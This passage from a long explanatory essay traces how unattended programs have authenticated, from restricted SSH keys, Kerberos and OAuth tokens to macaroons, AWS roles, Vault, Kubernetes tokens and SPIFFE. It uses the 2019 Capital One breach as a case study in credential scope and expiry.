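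Once the thief can connect from the right address, he can run the dump as often as he likes. Each time he gets the whole customer table, including customers who joined after he stole the key. He can't open a command line, read the payroll or delete anything. If he sends a command to delete a table, the server ignores it and sends him another copy of the customer records. This assumes that the engineer wrote the dump program to read only that table and to ignore the caller's instructions. OpenSSH passes the caller's original request to the program, and a carelessly written program might carry it out.

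He can't use the database server as a relay either. The "command" option alone would not have prevented this, and *sshd(8)* warns that callers may still request forwarding unless the entry forbids it.

The thief also cannot add a key of his own to authorized_keys, so he loses access as soon as the engineer deletes the stolen key's line. With an unrestricted key, he could have logged in from anywhere, run any command the account allowed and, on most systems, installed a second key that would still work after she removed the first. A narrow scope therefore makes revocation more reliable. But if she never notices the theft, the stolen key will keep working for years.

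Current versions of OpenSSH accept an end date in the same entry, through the "expiry-time" option. If the engineer sets it to June 30, the stolen key stops working that day. The backup also fails unless she has extended the date, but someone will notice that failure. She has to edit the date by hand on every server that accepts the key, and the thief can use the key for months between edits.

Some organizations still rely mainly on restrictions. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Automation in the context of multifactor authentication* gives rules for jobs that connect to its research clusters when nobody is present to supply a second login factor. Users must tell support staff which commands the job will run. The key must have all three of the limits in the example, and its address pattern must fix at least the first three of the four numbers, which leaves at most 256 addresses.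 The rules do not mention an end date. At the German university RWTH Aachen, an administrator must approve any key tied to a command before it works, according to the university's *Adding an SSH Key to your HPC account*.

In *Read this first*, the Swedish supercomputer center NSC asks users to consider having a job on the cluster fetch data, so that an outside machine doesn't have to log in to deliver it. The job then needs a credential for the outside machine, so a secret still has to be stored, but on the cluster instead.

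### Why not Kerberos?

Ylonen and colleagues recommended restricted SSH keys for automation and advised against Kerberos, even though Kerberos tickets expire and ordinary SSH keys don't. One of their two main objections was that a program that has logged in once with Kerberos can enter any server in the same network that accepts Kerberos and has an account with the same name. An automated job should reach only a few named machines, but administrators can easily give it wider access by accident. The other objection was that widely used SSH software could not limit a Kerberos login to one command.

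These objections are about scope. Kerberos also had little advantage in lifetime for unattended jobs, because their keytabs, like SSH keys, didn't expire. Choosing a restricted SSH key over a keytab therefore made a job's access much narrower with very little loss of expiry.

Ylonen and colleagues also argued that keys were easier to audit, because an administrator can see what access a machine permits by inspecting it. This is only partly true, because the authorized_keys file shows which keys the machine accepts but not who has copies of the matching private keys. Ylonen and colleagues considered a complete inventory of private keys infeasible, since a key is small enough to write on paper. They recommended listing every authorized_keys entry instead, finding an owner for each and removing those that nobody could justify.

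### Certificates that expire

OpenSSH also supports certificates. A certificate authority, a server the company trusts to certify users, signs a user's public key together with a list of names and an expiry time. The user presents this certificate when she logs in and proves that she has the private key. Other servers need only the authority's public key, so nobody has to add her key to each of them.

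Ylonen and colleagues had doubts about using certificates for SSH logins in 2015. Once a server trusts a certificate authority, its own files no longer show who can log in, because that depends on which certificates the authority has issued. Most organizations kept no systematic record of those certificates, and there was no certificate authority for OpenSSH built to withstand attack.

Several large companies built their own systems for issuing SSH certificates. Facebook's *Scalable and secure access with SSH* describes one in which engineers first logged in to an intermediate machine using two-factor authentication. That machine then obtained a certificate listing the groups of servers the engineer could enter. Every server had a short list of the groups it accepted. Its log recorded the name and serial number on the certificate, so Facebook could tell who had logged in even when everyone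 used the same administrator account. Facebook advised others to track every certificate they issued and to consider lifetimes of about 24 hours.

Netflix went further, with a system whose certificates gave access to a cloud machine for five minutes. Bryan Payne, who led its product security team, described the system in an interview for QCon New York's *BLESS*. In *Managing SSH Access Without Managing SSH Keys*, Niall Sheridan (2017) quoted NIST's complaint about untracked keys to an audience of engineers and proposed certificates as the solution.

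Research centers also adopted short-lived SSH certificates. NERSC, a US supercomputing center, no longer accepts login keys that never expire, and its certificates last 24 hours by default (*Using sshproxy*). Finland's CSC requires 24-hour certificates on its Roihu system (*SSH keys*). CSCS, the Swiss national center, gives people one-day certificates, and its *Using SSH* explains how to revoke one early by its serial number.

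Short-lived certificates resolve much of the doubt about auditing. A server's files still don't show who can log in, but the certificate authority's records can, if it keeps them. Gaps in those records also matter less, because an unrecorded certificate stops working within a day, while an unrecorded line in authorized_keys may work for years.

A thief who steals the certificate authority's signing key can make certificates for any user with any expiry date, just as a thief with SLAC's file-system key could make tokens. Netflix kept its signing key in Amazon's key-management service, according to Russell Lewis, who presented the system. This only partly addresses the risk. Netflix also published the code for others to use, but has since announced on the *BLESS* project page that it no longer plans to maintain it.

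Most of these arrangements are for people, who can log in again every morning, and are harder to apply to unattended programs. NERSC (2019) offered longer certificates for automated work, lasting a week for example. Permission to request them typically expired after a year, so a forgotten workflow would eventually lose access. Users requested certificates with a password and a one-time code, so presumably somebody had to come back every week, as researchers with renewable Kerberos tickets did.

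CSCS gives scripts certificates that last one minute. CSCS's *Service Accounts* explains that before each command, a script sends a stored API key (a long secret string) to one CSCS service to get a token, then exchanges the token for a certificate at another. A certificate copied from the disk is soon useless, although a connection that is already open continues after the certificate expires. The scheme has the same weakness as the password vault. The API key lasts much longer than a certificate, and a thief who copies it can presumably request certificates for their own SSH key until CSCS or the script's owner replaces the API key.

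A certificate can also limit its holder to a source address and a command, and the server enforces these limits along with any in authorized_keys. If the authority put them into every certificate it issued to the backup script, a thief with the API key could still get only the customer table, and only from the backup machine.

### Windows service accounts

Windows networks had a similar problem with passwords. A Windows service is a background program that logs in with an account name and password stored on the machine. Administrators often gave it an ordinary account and selected the option "Password never expires", because after a password change the service couldn't restart on a machine until someone entered the new password there. Microsoft introduced managed service accounts in Windows Server 2008 R2. Windows gives these accounts long random passwords and replaces them automatically,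 every 30 days by default, so nobody has to know or type them. At first, each account worked on only one machine, but Windows Server 2012 added accounts that several servers could share, with a list of the machines allowed to fetch the current password. An intruder with administrator rights on one of those machines can fetch it too. Automatic rotation also leaves the account's permissions unchanged, so a service with administrator rights over the whole network keeps them.

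## 2005 to 2015: API keys, OAuth and acting for a user

SSH keys and keytabs gave a company's programs access to its own machines. During the 2000s, more of the data those programs needed was on other companies' websites. These sites offered an application programming interface (API), a set of web addresses that programs can send requests to. A program had to show whose account it was using, and many sites issued API keys for this.

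### The API key

An API key is a long random string that a program sends instead of an account name and password. Suppose the company's backup script uploads each night's copy to an online storage service. The engineer logs in to the service's website, creates a key and pastes it into the script's configuration file. The script includes the key in every request, and the service looks up the key to find the account.

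The setup takes a minute. Storing the key is somewhat safer than storing the account's password, because nobody reuses the key on other sites and the engineer can delete it without changing her password. But in the simplest design the key has all of the account's rights and no expiry date. Until somebody deletes the key, a thief who copies it from the script can download or erase every file the company has stored.

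An API key is also more exposed than an SSH key. A private SSH key never leaves the machine, but a script sends the whole API key with each request, so the key can end up in the logs of any server that handles the request. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) classes API keys, browser cookies and unlisted web links as "pure bearer tokens", with no conditions on their use.

### Giving one site the password to another

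An API key suits an engineer who writes her own script. But many people wanted to use a program run by another company, and that company often asked for their password. Birgisson and colleagues mention users who gave up passwords to fill an address book on LinkedIn or to collect their financial data on Mint.

Hardt (2012), the main OAuth 2.0 standard, lists the problems with sharing passwords this way. The second company had to store the password in a form it could read, and it could do everything the user could for as long as it liked. A break-in there exposed the password and all the data it protected. The user couldn't revoke one company's access without changing the password, which cut off all the others too. Every site also had to keep accepting passwords from programs, despite the security weaknesses of passwords.

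A small group of web developers wrote the first version of OAuth to end the practice. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, published version 2.0 in October 2012.

### How a program gets access without the password

Suppose Ana wants a printing company to print some of the photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site, an example the standard also uses. The printing company has already registered with the photo site, so it has a public identifier and a secret of its own, and the photo site has a record of the web address to which Ana's browser should return.

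1. Ana chooses "print from my photos" on the printing company's website. The website sends her browser to the photo site with the company's identifier, the scope it wants (for example, `photos.read`), the return address and a random value that it will check later.
2. The photo site asks Ana to log in on its own page. It shows her which company wants access and to what, and she approves.
3. The photo site sends her browser back to the return address with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
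4. The printing company's server sends the code directly to the photo site, along with its own secret.
5. The photo site checks both and replies with an access token and the token's lifetime, which is 3,600 seconds in the standard's example. It may add a refresh token.
6. The printing company requests the photos with the access token. The photo site checks that the token hasn't expired and that its scope covers the request.
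7. After an hour the access token stops working. The printing company sends the refresh token and its secret to the photo site and receives a new access token, without involving Ana.

The photo site sends a code in step 3 instead of the access token because anything that passes through a browser may stay in its history or leak to other sites. A thief who finds the code there also needs the printing company's secret to exchange it for a token. If the company has already used the code, the photo site must refuse it and should revoke the tokens it issued for that code.

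Anyone can take a phone app apart and read a secret stored in it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires such apps to use an extension called PKCE. The app generates a random value for each login, sends a digest of it in step 1 and sends the value itself in step 4, so another program that steals the code can't use it.

This delegation gives the printing company a limited right to act for Ana, and she can withdraw that right without affecting any other company's access. The photo site can also tell from the token whether Ana or the printing company requested a photo, which it couldn't do if Ana had shared her password.

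OAuth 2.0 still allowed a form of password sharing, in which a program collected the user's password and exchanged it for a token. Hardt meant this option for highly trusted programs and for moving old systems to OAuth, and admitted that it kept the practice OAuth was meant to end. The 2025 guidance forbids this option.

### Refresh tokens

In step 7 the printing company again depends on a stored secret. Hardt describes refresh tokens as "typically long-lasting", and the standard sets no final expiry date, whereas a renewable Kerberos ticket always had one. A series of one-hour access tokens may therefore depend on a bootstrap secret that works for years. That secret also covers everything Ana agreed to, even if each access token covers less.

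The arrangement still helps because the printing company sends the refresh token only to the server that issues tokens, never to the servers that hold photos, so it has fewer chances to leak. A thief also needs the printing company's secret to use the token, though one who breaks into the company's server will probably find both. The company can then change its secret to disable every stolen refresh token at once, which is much faster than revoking them one by one. This matters to a company that holds tokens for thousands of customers, and thieves have since targeted such companies.

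A phone app has no secret of its own, so a thief needs only its refresh token to keep renewing access until somebody notices. Rotating the token, or replacing it at every use, limits how long he can do this. Suppose the app renews every hour and a thief copies its refresh token at noon. Even if the thief renews first, the app presents the outdated token within the hour, and the photo site revokes the replacement. The thief can renew for at most an hour or so, and his access ends when his last access token expires.

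Rotation does little to expose a stolen token if Ana has stopped using the app, because the app never presents the outdated token. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that refresh tokens expire after a period of disuse, but the thief's renewals would keep this one active. Rotation also doesn't stop an intruder who keeps access to the phone.

With OAuth, a nightly job that acts for no particular user can send its own identifier and secret and get an access token in return, so it doesn't need a refresh token. The secret has the same role as a keytab.

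### Scopes as a form of least privilege

With `photos.read`, the printing company can't delete Ana's photos or read her messages. But she wanted prints of only ten photos, and the scope covers all the photos in her account, including any she uploads next year. Each site defines its own list of scopes, so she can't grant less access unless the photo site offers a narrower one. Hardt advises programs to request the minimum they need, which in practice means the narrowest scope on the list that still lets them do the job.

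Even the narrowest permission a program can request may be very broad. On GitHub, where programmers store code in projects called repositories, a program that wants to read a user's private code through OAuth has to request the scope `repo`. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, this scope gives the program full read and write access to the user's public and private repositories, and lets it manage invitations, team memberships and other resources of organizations the user belongs to. GitHub acknowledges in *Authorizing OAuth apps* that "you can't scope source code access to read-only", and a program gets access to all of the user's private repositories or none. Travis CI, a service that tests code automatically, listed `repo` among the scopes its older GitHub connection requested. Anyone who stole one of these tokens could have changed users' code, although testing mainly requires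 reading it.

Some of GitHub's scopes are much narrower. A program with `repo:status`, for example, can record whether code passed its tests but can't see the code. But GitHub had to decide in advance which combinations people would need, and it didn't offer read-only access to one private repository.

Users also have to consent before anyone knows what the program will do. This hardly matters for a printing company, which does the same job every time. A programming tool, however, may need one repository today and a different one next month. Developers can request more access later, but each request interrupts the user, so developers have a reason to ask at the start for everything the tool might need.

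The access a user approves can grow afterwards. A GitHub token allows whatever its owner may do, within its scopes, so when she joins a new project, a token she approved two years ago may reach that project too. Her consent can also affect other people, because approving an OAuth app for her own account gives it access to her employer's repositories unless the employer has restricted such apps.

### GitHub's personal access tokens

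GitHub also lets users create personal access tokens for their own scripts. These are API keys that GitHub accepts in place of a password. The original kind, now called "classic", uses the scopes described above. GitHub (2022) introduced a second kind, the fine-grained token, which the owner can limit to a single repository.

Suppose an engineer writes a script that copies one private repository every night. The table compares the two tokens she could give it, based on GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* and *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*.

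| | Classic token with `repo` | Fine-grained token |
|---|---|---|
| **Private repositories a thief could reach** | Every one the engineer can reach | The one she selected |
| **What he could do to the code** | Read and change it | Read it |
| **What her employer can control** | Whether to accept classic tokens at all | Whether to approve each token |
| **Longest lifetime under an organization's default policy** | No limit | 366 days |

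The fine-grained token is much closer to the SSH key that runs one command, but it lacks that key's limit on where requests may come from. One user asked for such a limit in GitHub's feedback thread on the new tokens.

Classic tokens have stayed in use partly because a fine-grained token can't reach several organizations at once, use GitHub's package storage or contribute to a public project that its owner hasn't joined. GitHub says it is working on these gaps. Another reason is that classic tokens can last forever. *"Classic" Personal Access Token (PAT) Requirements and Risks*, by the developers of Scorecard, a tool that checks the security of open-source projects, calls this a classic token's only benefit and strongly discourages using one with Scorecard. The token would need permission to change the repository, and the project stores it where all its maintainers' automated jobs can use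 it, so one maintainer could impersonate another.

GitHub originally required fine-grained tokens to expire, but users can now create ones that don't, unless an organization's or enterprise's policy forbids it. GitHub deletes classic tokens that nobody has used for a year, which removes forgotten tokens but not a stolen one that the thief keeps using.

Finer permissions also give the engineer more settings to get right. GitHub now lists more than 70 permissions for fine-grained tokens, and she can set most of them to read or write. CCBR's *Fine-Grained Personal Access Tokens*, a guide from a group at the US National Cancer Institute, shows one way people cope. The institute requires users to replace their tokens at least every 90 days, but the guide tells them to select "All repositories" when creating one. The token expires fairly soon, but until then it can reach every repository of the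 chosen owner that its user can. Users don't have to edit the token whenever a new project starts, but they lose one of the main advantages of fine-grained tokens.

Both kinds of token act as the person who created them, so a script's changes appear under that person's name, and the script stops working if they lose access to the repository. For long-lived automation, GitHub recommends using a GitHub App instead. An app has its own identity and the same detailed permissions as a fine-grained token.

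### The objection to bearer tokens

A thief who copies one of these tokens can use it just as its owner would. This was one of the complaints of Eran Hammer, who had led the work on OAuth for more than five years. Hammer (2012) announced in July that he had resigned as lead author of OAuth 2.0 and withdrawn his name from it. He could not point to a single cause and called it "a case of death by a thousand cuts". He thought the demands of large companies had made the standard more complex and less likely to work the same way everywhere, and that it was less secure than version 1.0.

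In OAuth 1.0, a program normally signed each request with a secret that it didn't send, so someone who saw the request couldn't use its token to make a different request. OAuth 2.0 let programs send the token without a signature and relied on the encrypted connection to keep it private. Hardt also described a kind of token that came with a signing key, but that design never became a standard.

In *OAuth 2.0 and the road to Hell*, Bilbie (2012) agreed with Hammer after several weeks of writing software for the draft standard. He found it a mess, thought bearer tokens were bad if nothing but the encrypted connection protected them, and wanted signatures back.

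Bray (2012), who worked at Google, defended the standard in *Oauth2 dead*. He wrote that large numbers of programs already used it to reach Google's services, that Google's security specialists considered it good enough, and that it had done away with passwords. He accepted Hammer's point about the demands of large companies but thought the standard's core had survived them. A reader, James Roper, objected that Google could make any standard succeed because outside developers would write whatever software was missing, while small companies needed a standard that simply worked. Hardt conceded part of this in the standard itself, predicting that it would probably lead to many versions that couldn't work together.

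Bray and Bilbie were both right about security, because Bray was comparing bearer tokens with passwords and Bilbie was comparing them with signed requests. A token with a scope and an expiry time is clearly safer than handing over a password, but it is still easier to misuse than a signed request.

Encrypting the connection also doesn't protect a token after it arrives. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) cites software flaws such as Heartbleed, which let attackers read servers' memory, and published thefts of OAuth tokens. A program also has to reveal its token to every service it uses, and a malicious service can present that token to another. Limiting each token to one service, called its audience, prevents this, but Fett and colleagues report that many organizations have found that too cumbersome.

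### Tokens that need a key

The alternative is to tie the token to a cryptographic key, so that a service accepts it only from a program that proves it has the key. OAuth now has two standard ways to do this.

The first is mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption that secure websites use, and normally only the server proves its identity. With mutual TLS, the program also proves its identity, using its own key. When the photo site issues a token, it records a fingerprint of the program's public key. When the program later uses the token, the service compares that fingerprint with the key on the current connection and refuses the request if they differ.

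The second is DPoP, which also works for phone apps and programs inside web pages, where certificates are awkward to use. The program generates a key pair and proves that it has the private key when it requests a token. After that, it signs a short statement for every request. The statement includes:

- the web address and the type of request
- the time and a unique identifier
- a digest of the access token

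The service checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token and that the statement describes the request it received. A thief who copies only the token can't sign a statement. If he also copies a statement, he can at most repeat the same type of request to the same address for a short time, and a service that stores the identifiers of recent statements can refuse even that. Kerberos used a similar design in 1988, with its authenticator and session key, but in DPoP the service never receives the key that the program signs with.

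As with a Kerberos ticket, tying a token to a key doesn't protect it if a thief can copy both. Keeping the key in hardware that can't export it prevents him from copying the key, but he can still use the hardware to sign requests while he controls the program. He might also collect signed statements dated in the future for later use, unless the service requires each one to contain a value the service has just generated. This protection also doesn't prevent mistakes by the program that rightfully holds the token.

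Current standards still allow bearer tokens. In January 2025 Lodderstedt and colleagues recommended tying access tokens to a key but did not require it. For apps that can't keep a secret, they required the issuer to either tie refresh tokens to a key or rotate them. In 2026 GitHub still showed programs sending plain bearer tokens in its instructions, and warned users to "treat your access tokens like passwords".

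### Macaroons: tokens that the holder can restrict

A program sometimes has to give another program part of its access. Suppose a backup script has a token for everything the company keeps at the storage service, and it starts a second program to check last night's copy. With ordinary OAuth, the script can give the checker its own token or ask the issuer for a narrower one, a request that a later extension called token exchange standardized. Birgisson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a token called a macaroon, named after web cookies, that the script could narrow without asking the issuer.

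A macaroon relies on HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short digest. Nobody can compute the digest without the key, and nobody can work back from the digest to the key. The storage service has a secret key K and gives each macaroon an identifier. It computes the first signature from these two, and each added restriction produces a new signature, with the previous one as the key:

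```
sig0     = HMAC(K, id)
sig(i+1) = HMAC(sig(i), restriction)
```

The storage service issues the script a macaroon consisting of the identifier and sig0, which opens everything. The checker needs only to read, and last night's copy is in blocks 100 to 500 of the storage. The script therefore adds two restrictions:

```
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "blocks 100 to 500")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "read only")
```

It gives the checker the identifier, the two restrictions and sig2, but not sig0 or sig1. When the checker makes a request, the storage service starts from K, repeats the three computations and compares the result with sig2. If they match, it checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

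Suppose a thief copies the checker's macaroon and wants to delete the backup. If he erases the words "read only", the service will compute sig1, but he has only sig2. He can't compute sig1 from sig2, because that would mean recovering a key from its digest. He can add a restriction, for example by computing HMAC(sig2, "before 3 a.m."), but even a later expiry time wouldn't extend his access, because the service requires every restriction to hold. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) proved several versions of the design secure.

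The script can therefore create a token for a single task that lasts only seconds, without contacting the issuer, whereas OAuth scopes are usually set when the user consents. But the script still has to store its original macaroon. If that macaroon never expires, a thief who copies it can use all of its permissions indefinitely, and the narrow tokens made from it don't prevent this.

A restriction can also require proof from another service. In the paper's main example, a web forum gives a user called Bob read access to one stored block, provided that a separate login service confirms who he is. The login service issues a second macaroon as proof. This macaroon may last only seconds or minutes, so Bob's access ends soon after the login service stops confirming him. The storage service needs no direct connection to the login service and doesn't receive Bob's name.

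Macaroons have two technical limits. First, in the basic design, a service needs K to check a macaroon, but anyone who has K can also create macaroons with no restrictions, so unrelated services can't safely share K. Second, the storage service must understand each restriction. If it can't tell which files are invoices, the script can't limit a token to invoices. As with scopes, the service still decides which restrictions are available, although the holder can combine them freely and at any time.

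Madden (2024) showed how to combine macaroons with OAuth by adding restrictions on a token's scope, audience and expiry. His reasons against using macaroons included the lack of any standard and the unpopularity of the main software library.

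## 2011 to 2021: Temporary credentials for cloud programs

Keytabs, refresh tokens and macaroons all leave an unattended program with a long-lived secret to store. Cloud computing made it possible to remove that secret. A cloud provider starts each machine it rents out, connects it to the network and knows which customer is paying for it. The provider can therefore recognize requests from that machine and issue credentials to it, so the programs on it don't need a stored key to prove where they are running. An identity that the platform confirms in this way is called a workload identity.

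Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began issuing temporary credentials in 2011 and offered them to programs on its rented machines in 2012. Until then, customers had to copy permanent keys onto every machine and replace every copy whenever they changed the keys. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* notes that this is especially hard for machines that AWS starts on a customer's behalf, for example when a website gets busy.

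### A role on a virtual machine

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. A role is an AWS principal with no password or permanent key. Suppose the company's backup script runs on one of these machines and uploads its copies to S3, Amazon's storage service. The arrangement works like this:

1. An engineer creates a role for the backup.
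2. She writes its trust policy, which lists who may obtain credentials for the role. In this case she lists the EC2 service, so that a virtual machine can use the role.
3. She writes its permission policy, which lists the operations the role allows and the resources it allows them on, such as uploading files to one folder.
4. She attaches the role to the machine. AWS requires a separate permission for this, because otherwise anyone who could start a machine could attach an administrator's role to it and take the credentials.
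5. When the script runs, it sends a request to the metadata service at 169.254.169.254. Only software on the machine can reach this address, and AWS knows which role belongs to the machine.
6. The reply contains a key identifier, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time.
7. The script signs each storage request with the secret key and attaches the session token. AWS checks the signature, the expiry time and the role's permissions.
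8. Before the credentials expire, the script asks for new ones. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, these are available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, and AWS's standard programming libraries fetch them automatically.

Signing protects the requests, as it did in OAuth 1.0, but the metadata service returns the secret key and the session token together, so a thief who copies the reply can sign his own requests. Sébastien Stormacq of AWS demonstrated this in *Amazon GuardDuty Enhances Detection of EC2 Instance Credential Exfiltration*. He copied the credentials from one machine, pasted them into another that belonged to an unrelated account, and listed the contents of a private storage folder. The product he was announcing raises an alarm when someone does this, but it doesn't stop them.

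The role also belongs to the machine, not the script. Any program on the machine can query the metadata service, and a machine can have only one role at a time. If the backup shares a machine with a web server, each also gets the permissions the other needs.

The lifetime depends on how a program obtains the credentials. The table combines Stormacq's figure for virtual machines with the limits in AWS's *Methods to assume a role*.

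| How the program gets the role | Default lifetime | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| From the metadata service of its virtual machine | Set by AWS | 6 hours |
| By asking AWS for the role, using a user's credentials | 1 hour | 1 to 12 hours, as set on the role |
| By asking AWS for the role, using another role's credentials | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| By presenting a signed statement from an outside issuer | 1 hour | 1 to 12 hours, as set on the role |

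In the last three cases, a program can also request credentials that last as little as 15 minutes. An administrator can't shorten credentials from the metadata service by lowering the role's maximum duration, because that maximum doesn't apply to them.

AWS looks up the role's permissions when a request arrives, so an administrator who discovers a theft can act before the credentials expire. She can remove a permission from the role, or add a rule that refuses any credentials issued before a certain time. A stolen Kerberos ticket, by contrast, normally worked until it expired.

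### The Capital One breach

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, copied credit card applications from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. Krebs on Security (2019) reports that she downloaded nearly 30 gigabytes, and that the bank estimated the theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

Thompson had written a program that scanned millions of AWS addresses for badly configured machines, according to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025). One of the machines it found belonged to Capital One and was running a web application firewall, a program that inspects requests to a website before passing them on. An error in the firewall's configuration let her commands through to the server. The FBI's case agent, Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, describes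 three commands in a file she had posted on GitHub:

1. The first obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role", after the initials of the firewall.
2. The second used those credentials to list the folders in Capital One's storage. The file contained the names of more than 700.
3. The third copied the contents of whichever folders the role had permission to read.

AWS believed she had used server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request on the attacker's behalf. She couldn't reach the metadata service from outside, but the firewall could. If the firewall forwarded her request, the service would treat the request as the machine's own and return the credentials, which the firewall would pass back to her.

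Credentials for a role on a virtual machine are temporary, so by AWS's figure the ones she took lasted at most six hours. But she didn't need that long to copy the data, because 30 gigabytes takes 40 minutes at 100 megabits per second.

Expiry didn't keep her out afterwards either. Martini reports that the bank's logs show someone using the role to list and copy folders on March 22 and to list them again on April 21. The March credentials had expired weeks earlier, so she must have fetched new ones, which took one command. Capital One found out on July 17, when a stranger emailed to say that its data seemed to be on GitHub. During the 117 days between the first copying and that email, anyone who knew about the faulty firewall could probably have fetched new credentials at any time.

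A narrower role would have stopped her. The public documents don't specify what the firewall needed from storage, but it evidently didn't need the credit card applications. Martini notes that the role didn't normally list folders. Between January 1 and July 20, it had read one of the stolen files only once, on the day of the theft. In a letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, told a senator that Capital One's permissions were "likely broader than intended". If the role had allowed the firewall only to write its own logs, AWS would have refused the second command, and the third would have copied nothing.

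What Thompson could do to her other victims also depended on the permissions of the roles she found. According to the Ninth Circuit, she obtained credentials from at least 200 organizations and copied data from at least 30, where "the credentials permitted" it. The court doesn't explain why she took nothing from the others. Some may have had narrow roles, and others may have had nothing she wanted. Some of the credentials let her start new servers, which she used to mine cryptocurrency at the customers' expense.

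Another limit on access reduced the harm at Capital One. The bank had encrypted some of the most sensitive details in the applications or replaced them with substitute values. The bank said that Thompson had obtained less than 1 percent of the Social Security numbers, though she still got about 140,000 of them and 80,000 bank account numbers. The firewall's role could read the files but evidently couldn't recover most of the hidden values.

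Capital One and AWS each received part of the blame. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Amazon, which they said "knew, or should have known" about the weakness, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's Senate office. They pointed out that Google had protected its customers against this kind of forgery since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017. AWS called their letter baseless and said an intruder with so much access could have used several other methods. That is plausible for Capital One, but the number of other customers whose credentials Thompson obtained suggests AWS could have prevented many thefts with one change to its service.

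Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined the bank $80 million. The OCC (2020) said the bank had failed to set up an effective way of assessing risks before it moved major systems to the cloud, and had been slow to correct the problem.

### What the new metadata service fixed

AWS released a second version of the metadata service in November 2019. In the first version, any program that could send an ordinary web request to the right address got the credentials. In the second, the program must first ask for a session token, which lasts up to six hours, and then include that token in every further request. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains how this blocks forged requests:

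- The program must ask for the token with a PUT request, a type that websites rarely use. AWS tested other companies' firewalls and found that the vast majority don't pass these on when someone has misconfigured them.
- The metadata service refuses to issue a token if the request contains a header that intermediate servers usually add when they forward a request.
- By default, the network discards the reply containing the token if any machine tries to forward it, so the reply can't leave the machine that asked.

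If Capital One's server had accepted only the new version, Thompson's first command would probably have failed. But the change doesn't stop an intruder who can run his own programs on the machine, because he can send the PUT request himself. The metadata session token works only on the machine that requested it, but the role's credentials obtained with it can still work elsewhere, and they still allow everything the role allows.

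Cloud customers can restrict where credentials work by adding a condition to their policies, much as the "from" option restricts an SSH key. *State of Cloud Security* (2026), based on data from thousands of customers of the monitoring company Datadog, found that 55% of organizations on AWS had some such restriction, up from 40% in 2025. Most set it on individual storage folders, and very few set it across the whole organization.

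AWS left the old version of the metadata service on so that existing programs would keep working. In November 2023, it made the new version the only one enabled on machines launched by the simplest method, and it planned for new types of machine to use only the new version by default from mid-2024, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023). Six years after the breach, half of the AWS machines covered in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) required the new version, and older machines were less likely to require it. Customers can now require the new version for a whole account, but according to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*, this doesn't affect machines already running with the old version enabled.

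### Database passwords on demand

Many databases accept only account names and passwords, so a program can't log in to them with a cloud role. In 2015, the software company HashiCorp released Vault, a program that can create a database account each time another program needs one.

An administrator gives Vault a database account that can create other accounts, along with a template for the permissions each new one should have. When the backup script asks for access, Vault checks the script's identity. If Vault accepts an AWS role as proof, the script still needs no stored secret. Vault then creates an account with a random name and password, grants it the permissions in the template and sends the login details to the script with a lease of, say, one hour. The script can extend the lease up to a maximum the administrator has set. When the lease ends, Vault deletes the account.

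A copied password therefore stops working even if no one rotates it, unlike a secret copied from an ordinary password vault. Each run of the backup also has its own account, so the database's log shows which run read which table, and an administrator can cancel one lease without affecting the others.

But Vault needs a powerful account of its own. An attacker who controls the Vault server can create database accounts with any permission Vault can grant. The backup also can't start if Vault is unavailable at two in the morning.

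### Kubernetes tokens

Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014, runs large numbers of programs across a group of machines and moves them between machines as needed. It runs programs in units called pods. Each pod has a service account, and programs in the pod send a token for that account with their requests to the Kubernetes control server.

Kubernetes service account tokens originally never expired, and all pods with the same service account shared one. Since 2021, Kubernetes has by default created a separate token for each pod. Software on the machine running the pod requests the token from the control server and puts it in a file that the pod can read. The token is signed and lists the service account, the pod's unique identifier, the audience and the expiry time. The software normally replaces it about once an hour.

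When Kubernetes deletes a pod, the control server stops accepting the pod's token, even if the token hasn't expired. A thief who copied the token therefore loses access to the control server too. But an outside service that checks only the token's signature and expiration time will accept it until it expires.

Some older programs read the token file only once, at startup, so they would have broken if tokens expired after an hour. Kubernetes therefore made the tokens it automatically supplied valid for up to a year by default, although it still replaced the file every hour. A token stolen from a long-running pod could work for months. The new tokens also didn't change what a service account was allowed to do.

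### SPIFFE identities

SPIFFE is a set of open standards for giving programs identities that work across different clouds and a company's own machines. A SPIFFE identity looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://example.com/nightly-backup`. SPIRE, the best-known software for issuing these identities, consists of a central server and a helper program on every machine.

The helper first proves which machine it is on. On AWS, it can present an AWS-signed document describing the machine. When the backup script starts, it connects to the helper without a password. The helper gets details about the connecting process from the operating system, such as its user account and program file, and compares them with rules that an administrator has registered. If they match, the script receives a private key and a certificate containing its SPIFFE identity. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and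 the helper supplies a new one before it expires.

The script can then use the certificate for mutual TLS with any service that trusts the issuer. A web server on the same machine would get a different identity, whereas an AWS role would cover both programs. But the helper relies on what the operating system reports, so an intruder with administrator rights can pose as any program on the machine. Like Kerberos, SPIFFE leaves authorization to each service.

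### Build systems

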